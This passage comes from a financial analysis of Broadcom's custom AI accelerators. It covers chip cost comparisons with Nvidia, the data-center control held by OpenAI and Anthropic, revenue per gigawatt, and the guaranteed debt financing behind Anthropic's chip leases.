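| Tokens per hour | 59.4 million | 49.5 million | 49.5 million |
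| Cost per million tokens | 4.0 cents | 2.4 cents | 1.6 cents |

The costs are low because the count includes prompt tokens, which a chip processes much faster than it generates output tokens, and because the chips are never idle. Only the differences between the columns matter here.

If Jalapeño costs half as much per chip as a GB300, it lowers the cost per token by only 38 percent, because each chip does less work. If it costs half as much per gigawatt, it lowers the cost per token by 59 percent. Tan was answering a question from Stacy Rasgon about dollars per gigawatt, so he may have meant the saving per gigawatt. Jalapeño would remain cheaper per token than the GB300 up to a price of about $75,000.

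In the comparison by Shan and colleagues, Jalapeño produced about the same output per dollar as Vera Rubin, so the same savings would not apply against Vera Rubin. However, Jalapeño was running without speculative decoding.

### Why a custom chip can win

A GPU must suit many customers, so each of them pays for some circuitry it doesn't use. At the Hot Chips conference in August, Google's engineers argued that this circuitry takes up chip area and part of the power budget, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Google therefore now has separate designs for training (the v8t) and inference (the v8i). The v8i has about 64 percent more memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than the v8t, because a chip generating answers spends much of its time waiting for data.

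OpenAI went further in the same direction with Jalapeño, which has nearly twice as much bandwidth per petaflop as a Rubin GPU, and about 1.8 times as much per watt even when Rubin runs at its lower power rating. OpenAI also gave each group of processor cores its own nearby section of memory. Data takes a longer route in a GPU, which hides the delay by working on large batches. This helps explain why Jalapeño's lead is greatest when it serves few users.

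The tests don't quite support Tan's claim that Jalapeño shows a chip designed for one company's models will outperform any GPU. OpenAI got its results on models that were not part of the chip's original production plan, two of them from other developers. Shan and colleagues call Jalapeño a general inference chip. Its advantage seems to come more from not having to support training or old software than from fitting any particular model.

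Buying from Broadcom instead of Nvidia would lower the price of a product by about 19 to 34 percent if the production cost stayed the same. Nvidia's gross margin was 73.4 percent in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a product it sold for $100 would cost $26.60 to make. Broadcom would sell the same product for about $81 at its chip segment's 67 percent margin, or about $67 at the roughly 60 percent margin on the revenue it added between May and August. To save 50 percent, the custom chip must also be cheaper to make or do more work for its production cost.

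### What the buyer takes on

The buyer of a custom chip pays for the design whether or not the chip succeeds. Suppose the design costs $1 billion. OpenAI's planned 1.3 gigawatts would power about a million Jalapeño chips, so the design would add about $1,000 to the cost of each. For a company that needs only 50,000 chips, it would add $20,000 per chip, which is most of the saving in the example above. This is a strong reason to believe Tan's claim that few companies will attempt a custom chip.

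Large buyers can also fail at custom chips. Shan and colleagues observe that Meta's and Microsoft's accelerator programs have not succeeded, although both companies started long before OpenAI. Looking only at the chips from Google and OpenAI, which did succeed, makes custom design seem easier than it is. Meta's record is also a reason for caution about the 3 gigawatts that Tan expects the company to deploy.

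Software is a continuing expense. Each new family of models needs its own kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a particular chip. Some of Jalapeño's kernels are about 3,000 lines long. Nvidia's customers can rely on years of existing work, and Vera Rubin can run kernels written for Blackwell. Futurum's *Google Splits Its TPU Line to Enter the Era of Agentic Silicon* warns that splitting the TPU into two designs adds to the software complexity that already makes TPUs hard to use outside the leading AI labs.

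AI is making this work easier. OpenAI's engineers used its coding agent, Codex, to get the three public models running well on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. If that continues, Nvidia's software will do less to keep customers on its GPUs, at least customers with capable models and engineers of their own.

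The greatest risk with a custom chip is that models change while it is in development or in use. Ironwood is already anample of this. It was Google's first TPU with direct support for eight-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a wider range of values than eight-bit integers, but Nvidia's chips had added support for four-bit floating-point numbers by the time Anthropic and Google were installing Ironwood in volume. Ironwood's arithmetic unit also works on blocks 256 numbers wide, while GPT-OSS splits part of its calculation into pieces only 64 wide, so the unit can use at most a quarter of its capacity on that part.

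A company that designs both its models and its chips can avoid such mismatches by choosing dimensions that suit the hardware. Google does this with Gemini. Anthropic can also fit its models to the TPU, but it doesn't control the design of the next one. OpenAI tried to reduce the risk by making Jalapeño work well with small blocks. It also uses the same chips to process prompts and generate answers, so that it can adjust when the balance between the two changes.

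### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that when electricity is scarce, a cheap chip is a poor bargain if it does less work per watt. At the Computex trade show in 2026, he said that for a company with one gigawatt of power, "throughput per watt is revenue," according to Shan and colleagues.

Huang's argument is strong if a gigawatt could earn $30 billion a year, as Tan estimates. A chip that does 13 percent less work with the same power would then cost its owner about $4 billion a year in lost revenue. Over five years, that would cancel the $20 billion saved by halving a $40 billion chip bill. But the argument favors whichever chip does more work per watt, and Jalapeño did more in the only public comparison with Vera Rubin.

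Nvidia also points to how quickly its chips improve. CoreWeave reported that Vera Rubin produced 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200, and Nvidia says Vera Rubin can cut the cost of a token to as little as 1/35 of GB300's, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*. Ibarra and colleagues' July article traces CoreWeave's figure to a comparison with GB200 software from 2025. Typical gains are much smaller. Compared with a GB300 running software from July 2026, Vera Rubin produced about 2 times as many tokens per megawatt at up to 100 tokens a second for each user, and about 4 times as many at 200. Even a doubling with each generation would be enough for Nvidia to overtake a custom chip that arrived a year late.

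Nvidia's AI business is still much larger than Broadcom's. NVIDIA (2025) reported $51.2 billion of data center revenue for the quarter that ended on October 26, 2025, three times Broadcom's AI revenue in the quarter that ended in August 2026. At that rate, Nvidia was selling about $205 billion a year, compared with the $115 billion that Broadcom forecasts for fiscal 2027.

Broadcom's customers are using Nvidia's chips as well as Broadcom's. OpenAI says it will continue to deploy Nvidia's accelerators widely for training and inference. Google Cloud offers Vera Rubin systems alongside its own TPUs because, it says, "one size doesn't fit all." While computing capacity is scarce, Broadcom can meet its forecast with chips that are merely competitive with Nvidia's. If capacity became plentiful, customers could be more selective, and the gaps in the evidence for v8i would matter much more.

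## Whether OpenAI and Anthropic are becoming hyperscalers

A lab can commit to Broadcom's chips only if it decides which chips go into the data centers it uses. Vivek Arya raised this issue when he asked about the labs' dependence on cloud companies. According to StatementDog, Tan replied that OpenAI and Anthropic will be hyperscalers "in their own right", with their own chips and data centers and direct sales of model access. Millward quotes Tan as adding, "It's not speculation." Yet in the same answer Tan compared the two labs to geniuses in Outer Mongolia who need help getting to college, whereas established hyperscalers do not need Broadcom to arrange their financing.

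### What the word can mean

"Hyperscaler" usually means a company that runs its own very large data centers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also design accelerators, sell services directly and rent computing to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic do only some of these things.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Owns its data centers | Almost entirely leases | Relies mainly on partners |
| Controls leased data centers | Yes, at a small but growing number of sites | Harder to establish |
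| Designs its accelerators | No, it uses other companies' designs | Yes, with Broadcom |
| Sells model access directly | Yes | Yes |
| Rents computing to others | No established business | No established business |

Direct sales are weak evidence of who chooses the chips, since both labs built their businesses on rented computing. The ability to rent chips to others matters more if demand falls. Google can offer spare TPUs to its cloud customers, but a lab without a cloud business would have to find other companies to rent its spare chips or pay for them while they sit idle.

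Anthropic already resembles a hyperscaler in computing capacity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a projection by the construction newsletter Measured AI that Anthropic will have 5 gigawatts in 2026, about what Microsoft's Azure cloud had at the end of 2023. Other companies own most of that capacity.

### Anthropic's leased sites

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. By the end of June, it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Owning data centers does not seem to be its goal. Fortune (2026) quoted Dario Amodei as saying, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center."

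Anthropic leases chips and buildings under separate contracts, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. As Forlini explains, partners secure the land and power and manage the data center. The first such site opened in 2026.

The largest documented group of sites comes from a $50 billion program that Anthropic announced in November 2025 with Fluidstack, a data center operator. Epoch AI identified five sites with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. At one of them, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf owns the buildings through project companies and rents them to Fluidstack for an initial ten years. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and its operation. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google can cover the missed payments and take over the lease, or make a payment toward the project's debt.

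Google has given some form of support at all five sites. *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？* called Anthropic's chip financing the clearest sign yet that the company wants to depend less on clouds such as Google's and Amazon's. But Anthropic is relying on Google's credit to do so.

Several other arrangements give Anthropic varying amounts of control:

| Arrangement | Size | Owner of the site | Who supplies the chips |
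|---|---|---|---|
| Five Fluidstack sites | 1.43 GW | Project companies | Anthropic, which leases TPUs |
| TeraWulf campus in Kentucky | About 0.4 GW, in 2027 and 2028 | TeraWulf | Probably Anthropic |
| Theseus Infrastructure | Not announced | Macquarie funds and GIC | Probably Anthropic |
| Nscale campus in West Virginia | About 0.46 GW | Nscale | Nscale |
| Project Rainier | 2.3 GW planned | Amazon | Amazon |

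The Kentucky lease runs for 20 years, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus, a company that will build data centers and lease them to Anthropic. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, is a co-owner of Theseus.

Anthropic has put more of its own money into power. According to *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026), the company agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, which should become available over the next two years. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center provider's power contract, which would be hard for a company that could offer only other people's guarantees.

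Anthropic will remain a large cloud customer for years. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft together average about $34 billion a year, compared with about $25 billion for its TPU lease. The Amazon contract lasts until 2036. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can end any of the three cloud contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. Tan's "short term" could therefore last a decade, even if Anthropic's own sites grow faster than its cloud rentals.

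### OpenAI's chip in other companies' buildings

OpenAI has its own accelerator, which Anthropic lacks, but it relies heavily on other companies' data centers. In 2025 it announced plans with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts of additional US capacity. It also promised to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure cloud and $38 billion from Amazon's. These announcements are more than a year old, and OpenAI may have changed the contracts since. *Why There’s Another Wave of Neoclouds; AI Data Center Cooling Heats Up* reported that Nscale was raising billions of dollars to build data centers for OpenAI.

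Tan's claim is harder to test for OpenAI than for Anthropic because OpenAI has not published a share prospectus, so outsiders know much less about who owns its sites and who guarantees the rent.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is due to go into Microsoft's data centers, which shows that a lab can choose its chips without owning the data centers that house them. But the owner still has influence. If Broadcom did insist that Microsoft buy some of the first chips, Microsoft could have delayed Jalapeño by refusing.

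### What control means for Broadcom

Project Rainier is an example of what worried Arya. Amazon built the $11 billion campus for Anthropic and planned to install a million of its Trainium2 chips there by the end of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Broadcom can't sell XPUs for that space unless Amazon changes its plans. The same is true of the capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX, which uses Nvidia GPUs.

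At the Fluidstack sites, however, Anthropic's dependence on a backer helps Broadcom, because Google gains when Anthropic installs TPUs and Broadcom supplies those TPUs. At a Louisiana campus, according to Parekh, the developer Hut 8 is building the site, Fluidstack will operate it and Anthropic will bring the TPUs. Tan has a good answer to Arya for these sites, though that answer would be weaker if Google began steering Anthropic toward the TPUs Google develops with MediaTek.

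A lab that controls a data center can also fill it with chips from suppliers other than Broadcom. Some of Anthropic's power and data center contracts last 20 years, while its TPU lease lasts five. Broadcom would have to win three more five-year deals to supply the same building for the whole period.

The SpaceX contracts could give Broadcom an opportunity sooner. Zinner reports that Anthropic's spending under them should reach about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic canceled, it could spend the money on TPUs instead, provided it had enough powered buildings for them. But SpaceX could also cancel, which would leave Anthropic short of capacity until it found a replacement.

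Designing its own chip would give Anthropic still more control, and The Information has reported talks with Samsung about manufacturing one. OpenAI took about two years from starting design work to its first shipments, so a chip still under discussion is unlikely to affect Broadcom's fiscal 2027 results. It could affect orders after 2028.

### Whether a gigawatt earns $30 billion a year

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earns, on average across all its capacity, the $30 billion a year per gigawatt that Tan gave as a reason for Broadcom to support them.

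| | Annual revenue | Capacity | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | About $9 billion | 1.4 GW | About $6 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 3.6–5 GW | $14–19 billion |
| Anthropic, projection for 2028 | $190–200 billion | 12–15 GW | $13–16 billion |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | More than $20 billion | About 1.9 GW | About $11 billion |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | About $50 billion | At least 1.9 GW | At most $26 billion |

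Anthropic's capacity figures are Measured AI's estimates. The lower figures for 2026 and 2028 assume that capacity grows evenly through the year. The third-quarter revenue figure is four times the $16.956 billion that Rijo reported, and the 2028 projection is Anthropic's, as reported by Parekh. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published the company's 2025 figures in January 2026.

Revenue of $50 billion would give OpenAI $30 billion per gigawatt only if it were running on less than 1.7 gigawatts. It had more than that a year ago, so $30 billion per gigawatt can be ruled out even without a figure for its current capacity.

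Tan's figure is more plausible for a gigawatt used only to serve customers. Labs use much of their computing to train and test models, which brings in no immediate revenue. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. If Anthropic's gigawatts were split in the same proportion, each gigawatt serving customers would have earned at least three times the average, or more than $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.

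An estimate for the Louisiana campus is higher still, at $47 billion of revenue a year for each gigawatt of power it draws. The campus will draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable computing, and Parekh cites investors' and analysts' estimates that it could bring in $1.3 billion a month if Anthropic used it only for inference. Leasing the chips might cost $200 million a month, which would leave a gross margin of about 85 percent before the cost of training the models.

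Broadcom mostly sells the labs inference chips, so Tan may well have had this narrower measure in mind. But it leaves out the cost of training new models, which the labs must keep paying to stay competitive, so it is a poor guide to what they can afford. Anthropic projected that its training costs in 2026 would be more than twice its inference costs.

The figure also assumes that customers would buy the output of each new gigawatt at today's prices. That assumption is reasonable for the next gigawatt or two, since Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that demand exceeds the computing it has. The assumption is much less safe for the 16 gigawatts of Broadcom-made chips that Tan's plans would give Anthropic by the end of 2028. At $30 billion per gigawatt, those chips would bring in $480 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's revenue projection for 2028.

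Tan's 16 gigawatts are also hard to reconcile with a projection by the newsletter Measured AI of just over 15 gigawatts for Anthropic in 2028 from all suppliers, including Amazon and Microsoft. The projection may be too low, but if it is roughly right, Broadcom will supply Anthropic with several gigawatts less than Tan expects.

### What a gigawatt costs the labs

The labs can pay their computing bills while earning less than $30 billion a year per gigawatt. Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale about $45 billion over six years for 460 megawatts, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026). That is about $16 billion a year per gigawatt, close to what Anthropic now earns per gigawatt on average.

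Leasing the chips and the building separately should be much cheaper. The TPU lease costs Anthropic roughly $7 billion a year per gigawatt. The five Fluidstack sites needed about $10.6 billion of construction debt per gigawatt of computing equipment. Repaying that over ten years at 7.75 percent, the interest rate on Lake Mariner's debt, would cost about $1.6 billion a year. Electricity at a typical wholesale price of $50 a megawatt-hour adds around half a billion dollars a year. The total is about $9 billion a year per gigawatt, before operating costs and the developers' profit.

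The comparison is rough because Nscale's price covers different chips and more services. But a difference this large gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep moving toward sites it controls, and it is better evidence for Tan's prediction than the $30 billion figure.

An estimate from a conference on September 8 looks much worse for the labs, with token generation costing about $200 billion a year against $150 billion of revenue. If both amounts cover the same companies and the same year, they are inconsistent with Tan's figure of $30 billion in yearly revenue per gigawatt. Producing $150 billion would take 5 gigawatts, and each would have to cost $40 billion a year to run, far more than Nscale's price or the cost of a direct lease.

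The estimate makes more sense if revenue per gigawatt is lower. At Nscale's price, $200 billion would rent about 12 gigawatts, so $150 billion of revenue would be about $12 billion a gigawatt, not far below what Anthropic earns now. On this reading, the industry loses money at cloud prices, while Tan's figure is what a well-used gigawatt of inference chips might earn.

The conference figures can still support the case for XPUs. If custom chips halved the $200 billion cost, as Tan's cost claim implies, the $50 billion loss would become a $50 billion profit. But the labs would get those savings only after the chips were running, and they would need outside funding to install them.

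## How the chips for Anthropic and OpenAI are financed

Broadcom wants to be paid when it delivers a chip, but Anthropic and OpenAI take several years to earn back its cost, so lenders provide the money up front. By the end of October 2026, they had agreed to lend $98 billion in two deals for Anthropic, and Broadcom had promised to cover up to about $72.5 billion of the lenders' losses. These promises make the sales possible, but they leave Broadcom with much of the risk that its customer can't pay.

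### How the June deal works

On June 9, Apollo (2026) announced the AI XPV Platform with Broadcom and Blackstone's credit and insurance business. The partners planned to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for frontier labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Tan's September figures for those two labs total about 22 gigawatts, so the platform was meant to cover nearly all their purchases.

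The first deal provides $35 billion for more than 1 gigawatt of Anthropic's capacity, at the sites that Fluidstack operates. It works as follows:

1. A special purpose vehicle, a company set up only to hold these racks and the debt on them, borrows from investors by selling them notes.
2. The vehicle buys racks of Ironwood accelerators.
3. Anthropic leases the racks for five years.
4. The vehicle uses the rent to pay interest and gradually repay the notes.
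5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover part of what the investors are owed, but it can reduce the cost by selling the racks or taking over the lease.

Broadcom seems to have planned at first to buy the AI racks and lease them out itself, instead of through the vehicle. It wrote in its quarterly report that on June 8 it "arranged for an investor partner to take on" agreements to buy racks and lease them to a customer, which suggests Broadcom had been a party to those agreements. Tan's remark in June that Broadcom was providing Anthropic with computing capacity as well as chips is also consistent with such a plan. The deal relieved Broadcom of a very large purchase and left it with a guarantee.

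Broadcom probably receives much less than $35 billion for its chips, because racks contain parts from other companies and Google may take a share. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a purchase of Google's TPUs, and capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* names Google as the seller. This split helps explain how a gigawatt can require $35 billion from lenders when Broadcom's forecast implies only about $11.5 billion of revenue per gigawatt.

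### Who loses money first

Press reports put the layers of the June financing at these amounts:

| Layer | Amount | Supported by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | Yes |
| B notes, paying 8.5% interest | $4.5 billion | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | No |

Augment reported a figure of $25 billion for the A2 notes while Apollo and Blackstone were still selling the debt to other investors, so the amounts are approximate.

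If the rent stops, money from selling the racks goes first to the holders of the A notes, then to the holders of the B notes, and last to the owners of the equity. Apollo set up the vehicle, holds the equity and also buys the senior notes, according to capefearadvisors. Because the equity takes the first loss, Apollo has a reason to judge the deal carefully, but the equity is only about 2 percent of the total.

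Broadcom backs about 85 percent of the money. The investors who provided that share can rely on Broadcom's credit if Anthropic's fails, so their willingness to lend is weak evidence about Anthropic's credit. The B notes are better evidence, because their holders accepted 8.5 percent interest without that protection. Anthropic's prospectus shows a similar borrowing rate, 9 percent, on the notes that Broadcom will accept as rent.

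### What residual value support covers

Broadcom loses money under this promise only if Anthropic stops paying its rent and the racks are then worth less than the remaining supported debt. As long as Anthropic keeps paying, even a collapse in the price of used chips costs Broadcom nothing under the promise.

Suppose the vehicle starts with $30 billion of supported notes and repays $6 billion a year. The repayment schedule and the resale prices below are invented, and the example ignores unpaid interest and the cost of the sale.

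| Anthropic stops paying after | Supported debt left | Racks sell for | Broadcom pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $24 billion | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| 2 years | $18 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| 2 years | $18 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| 3 years | $12 billion | $5 billion | $7 billion |
| 4 years | $6 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion |

In the second case, the remaining $2 billion goes to the holders of the B notes, who still lose more than half their money if the vehicle has repaid none of it. In the other cases, they get nothing from the sale.

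Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion. The exposure grows as the racks go into service and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. The maximum is slightly below the $30 billion of supported notes, probably because Anthropic will have paid some rent on the first racks before the last ones arrive. Broadcom would lose the full $29 billion only if Anthropic defaulted at the peak and the racks were worthless.

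The quarterly report describes the promise as a backstop for Anthropic's lease obligations, which is broader than the phrase "residual value" suggests. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease and look for another company to use the racks, but it would have to pay the rent in the meantime. Anthropic seems to pay roughly $7 billion a year per gigawatt. A year's rent on one gigawatt would be about half of Broadcom's free cash flow for one quarter, so a single default of this size would be manageable.

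The resale price is the hardest part to estimate. If v8i delivers the full 80 percent gain in performance per dollar that Google promises, a buyer who cared only about that measure would pay at most 56 percent of the original price for a used Ironwood rack, or just under $20 billion for $35 billion of racks. A single new generation of chips could therefore expose Broadcom to a loss like the one in the first row of the table. Older chips also use more power for the same work, which makes them less attractive at sites with a fixed power supply.

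For now, the shortage of computing capacity keeps used chips valuable. But Anthropic is most likely to default if demand for AI models falls, which would also reduce other labs' need for chips. Used racks would then lose value just when Broadcom had to sell them, and its sales of new chips would probably be falling too.

Google is the most obvious buyer, since it runs its own models on TPUs and already supports the Fluidstack sites. GPUs would have many more potential buyers, which helps explain why lenders want a promise from Broadcom.

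### The $63 billion financing of October 26

Broadcom tried to arrange a much larger loan for the next batch of chips. On August 20, SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the money would support Anthropic and unnamed "other companies," which SiliconANGLE suggested might include OpenAI. The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*, also citing Bloomberg, described $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt, part of which Broadcom would guarantee, and about $30 billion of junior debt.

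The $63 billion deal announced two months later was for Anthropic alone. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes another special purpose vehicle, which will buy accelerators and networking products from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. The three banks are arranging the first-lien loans, which have the first claim on the equipment. Blackstone is the only provider of the committed part of the second-lien loans, which have the next claim. Apollo, which led the June deal, isn't among the lead partners.

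| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Equipment | Racks | Accelerators and networking |
| Broadcom's maximum support | $29 billion | About $43.5 billion |
| Share of the money without support | About 15% | About 31% |
| Start of deployment or deliveries | Mid-2026 | Calendar 2027 |

The figure of $43.5 billion is less certain than the others. Broadcom wrote that its support equals the first-lien part but did not give the amount. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report, attributes the figure to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026), Broadcom filed a notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 27 under Item 2.03, which covers new debts and obligations under off-balance-sheet arrangements.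 The filing shows that the obligation was important enough to report under that item, but it doesn't confirm the amount.

First-lien lenders obtained strong terms. They have the first claim on the chips, and Broadcom supports an amount equal to their whole loan, whereas the August plan had covered only part of the senior debt. They also benefit from the strict default terms in Anthropic's lease. 황 (2026) pointed out in *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* that Broadcom has not published the exact conditions under which it must pay. Those conditions could differ from the ones in June.

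If the reported split is right, investors nevertheless took more risk of their own than in June, because about $19.5 billion of the October financing has no support from Broadcom, compared with $5.3 billion in June. That is the best sign in either financing that outsiders trust Anthropic to pay. The smaller total suggests less trust, since lenders may have refused to provide $90 billion or more on acceptable terms, but Anthropic may also have needed less debt because it was about to raise money in its stock market listing.

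Nobody has announced how many gigawatts the $63 billion will buy. At the June deal's $35 billion per gigawatt, it would buy 1.8 gigawatts. But the equipment this time consists of Broadcom's own products, so Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt is a better guide. At $12 billion per gigawatt, the rate implied by Mizuho's estimate for Anthropic, the money would buy slightly more than the 5 gigawatts Tan expects in 2027. At Tan's range of $20 billion to $30 billion, it would buy 2.1 to 3.2 gigawatts.

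The dollar value of the financing matters more to the $115 billion forecast than the number of gigawatts. If Broadcom received nearly all of the $63 billion during fiscal 2027, the financing would cover more than half of the forecast. Some of the money will probably go to interest and fees, and some of the chips may arrive after the fiscal year ends in October 2027, but the deal is much firmer evidence than a claim of "line of sight."

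### The part that Broadcom lends itself

Thuener told analysts in September that Broadcom would rely on outside partners to judge and fund the assets "rather than providing the direct financing ourselves." That describes the XPV platform but not the notes in Anthropic's prospectus. By accepting up to $42 billion of those notes as rent, Broadcom would in effect lend Anthropic money to lease Broadcom's chips.

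Broadcom may also have to wait longer for its money than the outside lenders. If Anthropic used all the notes, it would pay about $83 billion of its $125.2 billion rent in cash, enough to repay a $63 billion loan over five years at about 10 percent interest. The lenders could therefore be fully repaid while Broadcom still held Anthropic's notes. This assumes that the October financing is repaid from the whole lease, which the companies haven't said.

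The notes expose Broadcom to a different risk from the guarantees. If Anthropic could not repay the notes and Broadcom had no claim on the chips, Broadcom would lose money even if the chips had kept their value. The notes and the two guarantees add up to about $114.5 billion that depends on Anthropic. Any likely loss would be far smaller, because Broadcom's exposure under the June deal should already be shrinking when the later amounts peak, and because used chips would be worth something.

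### The search for money for OpenAI

Both deals that Broadcom has announced are for Anthropic. In October, Broadcom was seeking $50 billion or more for OpenAI, and that financing was still under discussion when last reported.

Lenders have good reasons to be more careful with OpenAI than with Anthropic, because OpenAI has larger losses, a reported slowdown and no public prospectus. They could ask for a higher interest rate, a larger layer of funding that absorbs the first losses, or more support from Broadcom. If Broadcom supported the same share of a $50 billion loan as it did in the two Anthropic deals, it would take on another $35 billion to $41 billion of risk.

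A delay in the loans would not necessarily stop OpenAI from getting its 1.3 gigawatts of chips in 2027. OpenAI could pay for some of the chips from its own cash, though it would have less left to cover its losses. Broadcom could also ship before the loans were ready and wait for payment. That would protect its revenue forecast but leave it with more of the risk, and investors would probably notice the change first in its receivables rather than in its sales.

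### Whether Broadcom is underwriting its own sales

A supplier that guarantees its customer's debt can make demand look stronger than it is. Broadcom records the revenue up front, while any loss from the guarantee would come years later. If lenders would not have financed the chips without the guarantee, Broadcom earned some of today's revenue only by accepting that risk.

The possible loss is large compared with the profit on the chips. If Broadcom gets $11.5 billion to $21 billion in revenue from the gigawatt in the June deal, its gross profit would be roughly $7 billion to $13 billion at a gross margin of about 60 percent. An $8 billion payment, as in the third row of the example above, would cancel most or all of that. The October deal looks better for Broadcom. If the whole $63 billion went to its products, gross profit at the same margin would be about $38 billion, close to the $43.5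 billion maximum it might have to pay.

Credit rating agencies see the risk but don't consider it severe. Miller (2026) reports in *Understanding Broadcom's $35 Billion AI Financing and Its Implications for Investors* that S&P Global Ratings called the first deal "credit negative," meaning it weakens Broadcom's financial position. Broadcom kept its A- rating, which is comfortably investment grade. KSL reported that Moody's considered Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom did several such deals in a short time. Broadcom completed two in less than five months and was working on a third.

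Analysts at one bank put the cost of the full program at $370 billion and Broadcom's loss in a modeled worst case at $42 billion, which is less than a year of its free cash flow at the August quarter's rate. Broadcom could owe more than that, because its two existing guarantees have a combined maximum of about $72.5 billion. To arrive at the lower figure, the analysts must have assumed that some customers keep paying, that used chips keep some of their value or that the guarantees never peak together. Those assumptions are reasonable for an ordinary downturn, but they are weakest if both labs are short of money and nobody needs their old chips, which is the situation that matters most.

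The bank's total may also be too low. It estimates $370 billion for 20 gigawatts, or $18.5 billion per gigawatt, which is little more than half of what lenders provided for the first gigawatt. At the price of the June deal, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion. The bank's figure is plausible if most later deals cover only Broadcom's own products, as the October deal does, but the labs would then have to find other money for the rest of each rack.

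### How well Thuener's answer holds up

According to StatementDog, Thuener defended the financing by saying that sophisticated outside investors decide independently whether to fund the assets, and that Broadcom offers "modest residual value guarantees" only where necessary. Thuener said Broadcom considers the guarantees low risk because the labs' profits are growing and the chips hold their value. When Jack Adair of Melius asked whether $29 billion was typical for each future gigawatt, Thuener replied that Broadcom would evaluate each deal separately and had nothing to announce.

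The point about outside investors is partly right, because those who invested about $25 billion across the two deals without Broadcom's support had to judge Anthropic and the chips. But the holders of the debt that Broadcom supported, who provided about three quarters of the money, could largely judge Broadcom instead.

Thuener's word "modest" is harder to defend. Broadcom's maximum loss in the June deal was 83 percent of the amount financed, and less than eight weeks after the call Broadcom agreed to support about $43.5 billion more. The two maximums together exceed all the debt on Broadcom's own balance sheet. Thuener may have meant the expected loss, which could well be modest, since Anthropic has enough cash to pay its rent for some time.

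Deciding deal by deal lets Broadcom refuse bad terms, and the October financing shows it can get investors to take more of the risk. But this approach also means nobody outside the company can say how much Broadcom might eventually guarantee. If it supported the same share of the bank's $370 billion as it did of the October financing, 69 percent, it would guarantee about $255 billion over the life of the program, though not all at the same time.

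Tan said that four of the six XPU customers need no such help, but the other two account for about 70 percent of the capacity that customers plan to add in 2027 and 2028. A large part of the forecast would be at risk if lenders became unwilling to finance those two.

Nvidia, by contrast, announced plans in August with six financial firms, including Apollo and Blackstone, to bring more than $500 billion of outside money into AI computing over the long term. 황 reported that the financial firms are meant to value the equipment themselves, whereas Broadcom carries some of the risk that its chips lose value. Nvidia's plan had not yet been carried out, so it doesn't prove that lenders will finance GPUs without support. If they do, Broadcom's guarantees will be part of the real cost of selling custom chips, and comparisons of XPU and GPU prices should include them.

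### How much the loans reveal about demand

The financings are good evidence that Anthropic wants the chips it has ordered, since it would owe most of the rent even if it left the racks idle. Thuener said the platform is for cases "where demand is already locked in," which seems accurate for the capacity in these two deals.

They are weaker evidence that businesses and consumers will buy enough of Anthropic's output to make the chips profitable. Anthropic decided how much to lease, and Broadcom protects most of the lenders if that decision proves wrong. Those lenders can sensibly lend without believing that revenue will reach $30 billion per gigawatt, or even that Anthropic will survive all five years.

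The loans also provide little support for the fiscal 2028 forecast. At about $11.5 billion per gigawatt, the 15 gigawatts that Tan expects Anthropic and OpenAI to add in 2028 would bring Broadcom roughly $172 billion, three quarters of the $230 billion forecast for that year. Even if all $63 billion from the October deal went toward those chips, about $109 billion would still have to come from new loans, the labs' cash or Broadcom.

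## Whether chips, memory and data centers will be ready in time

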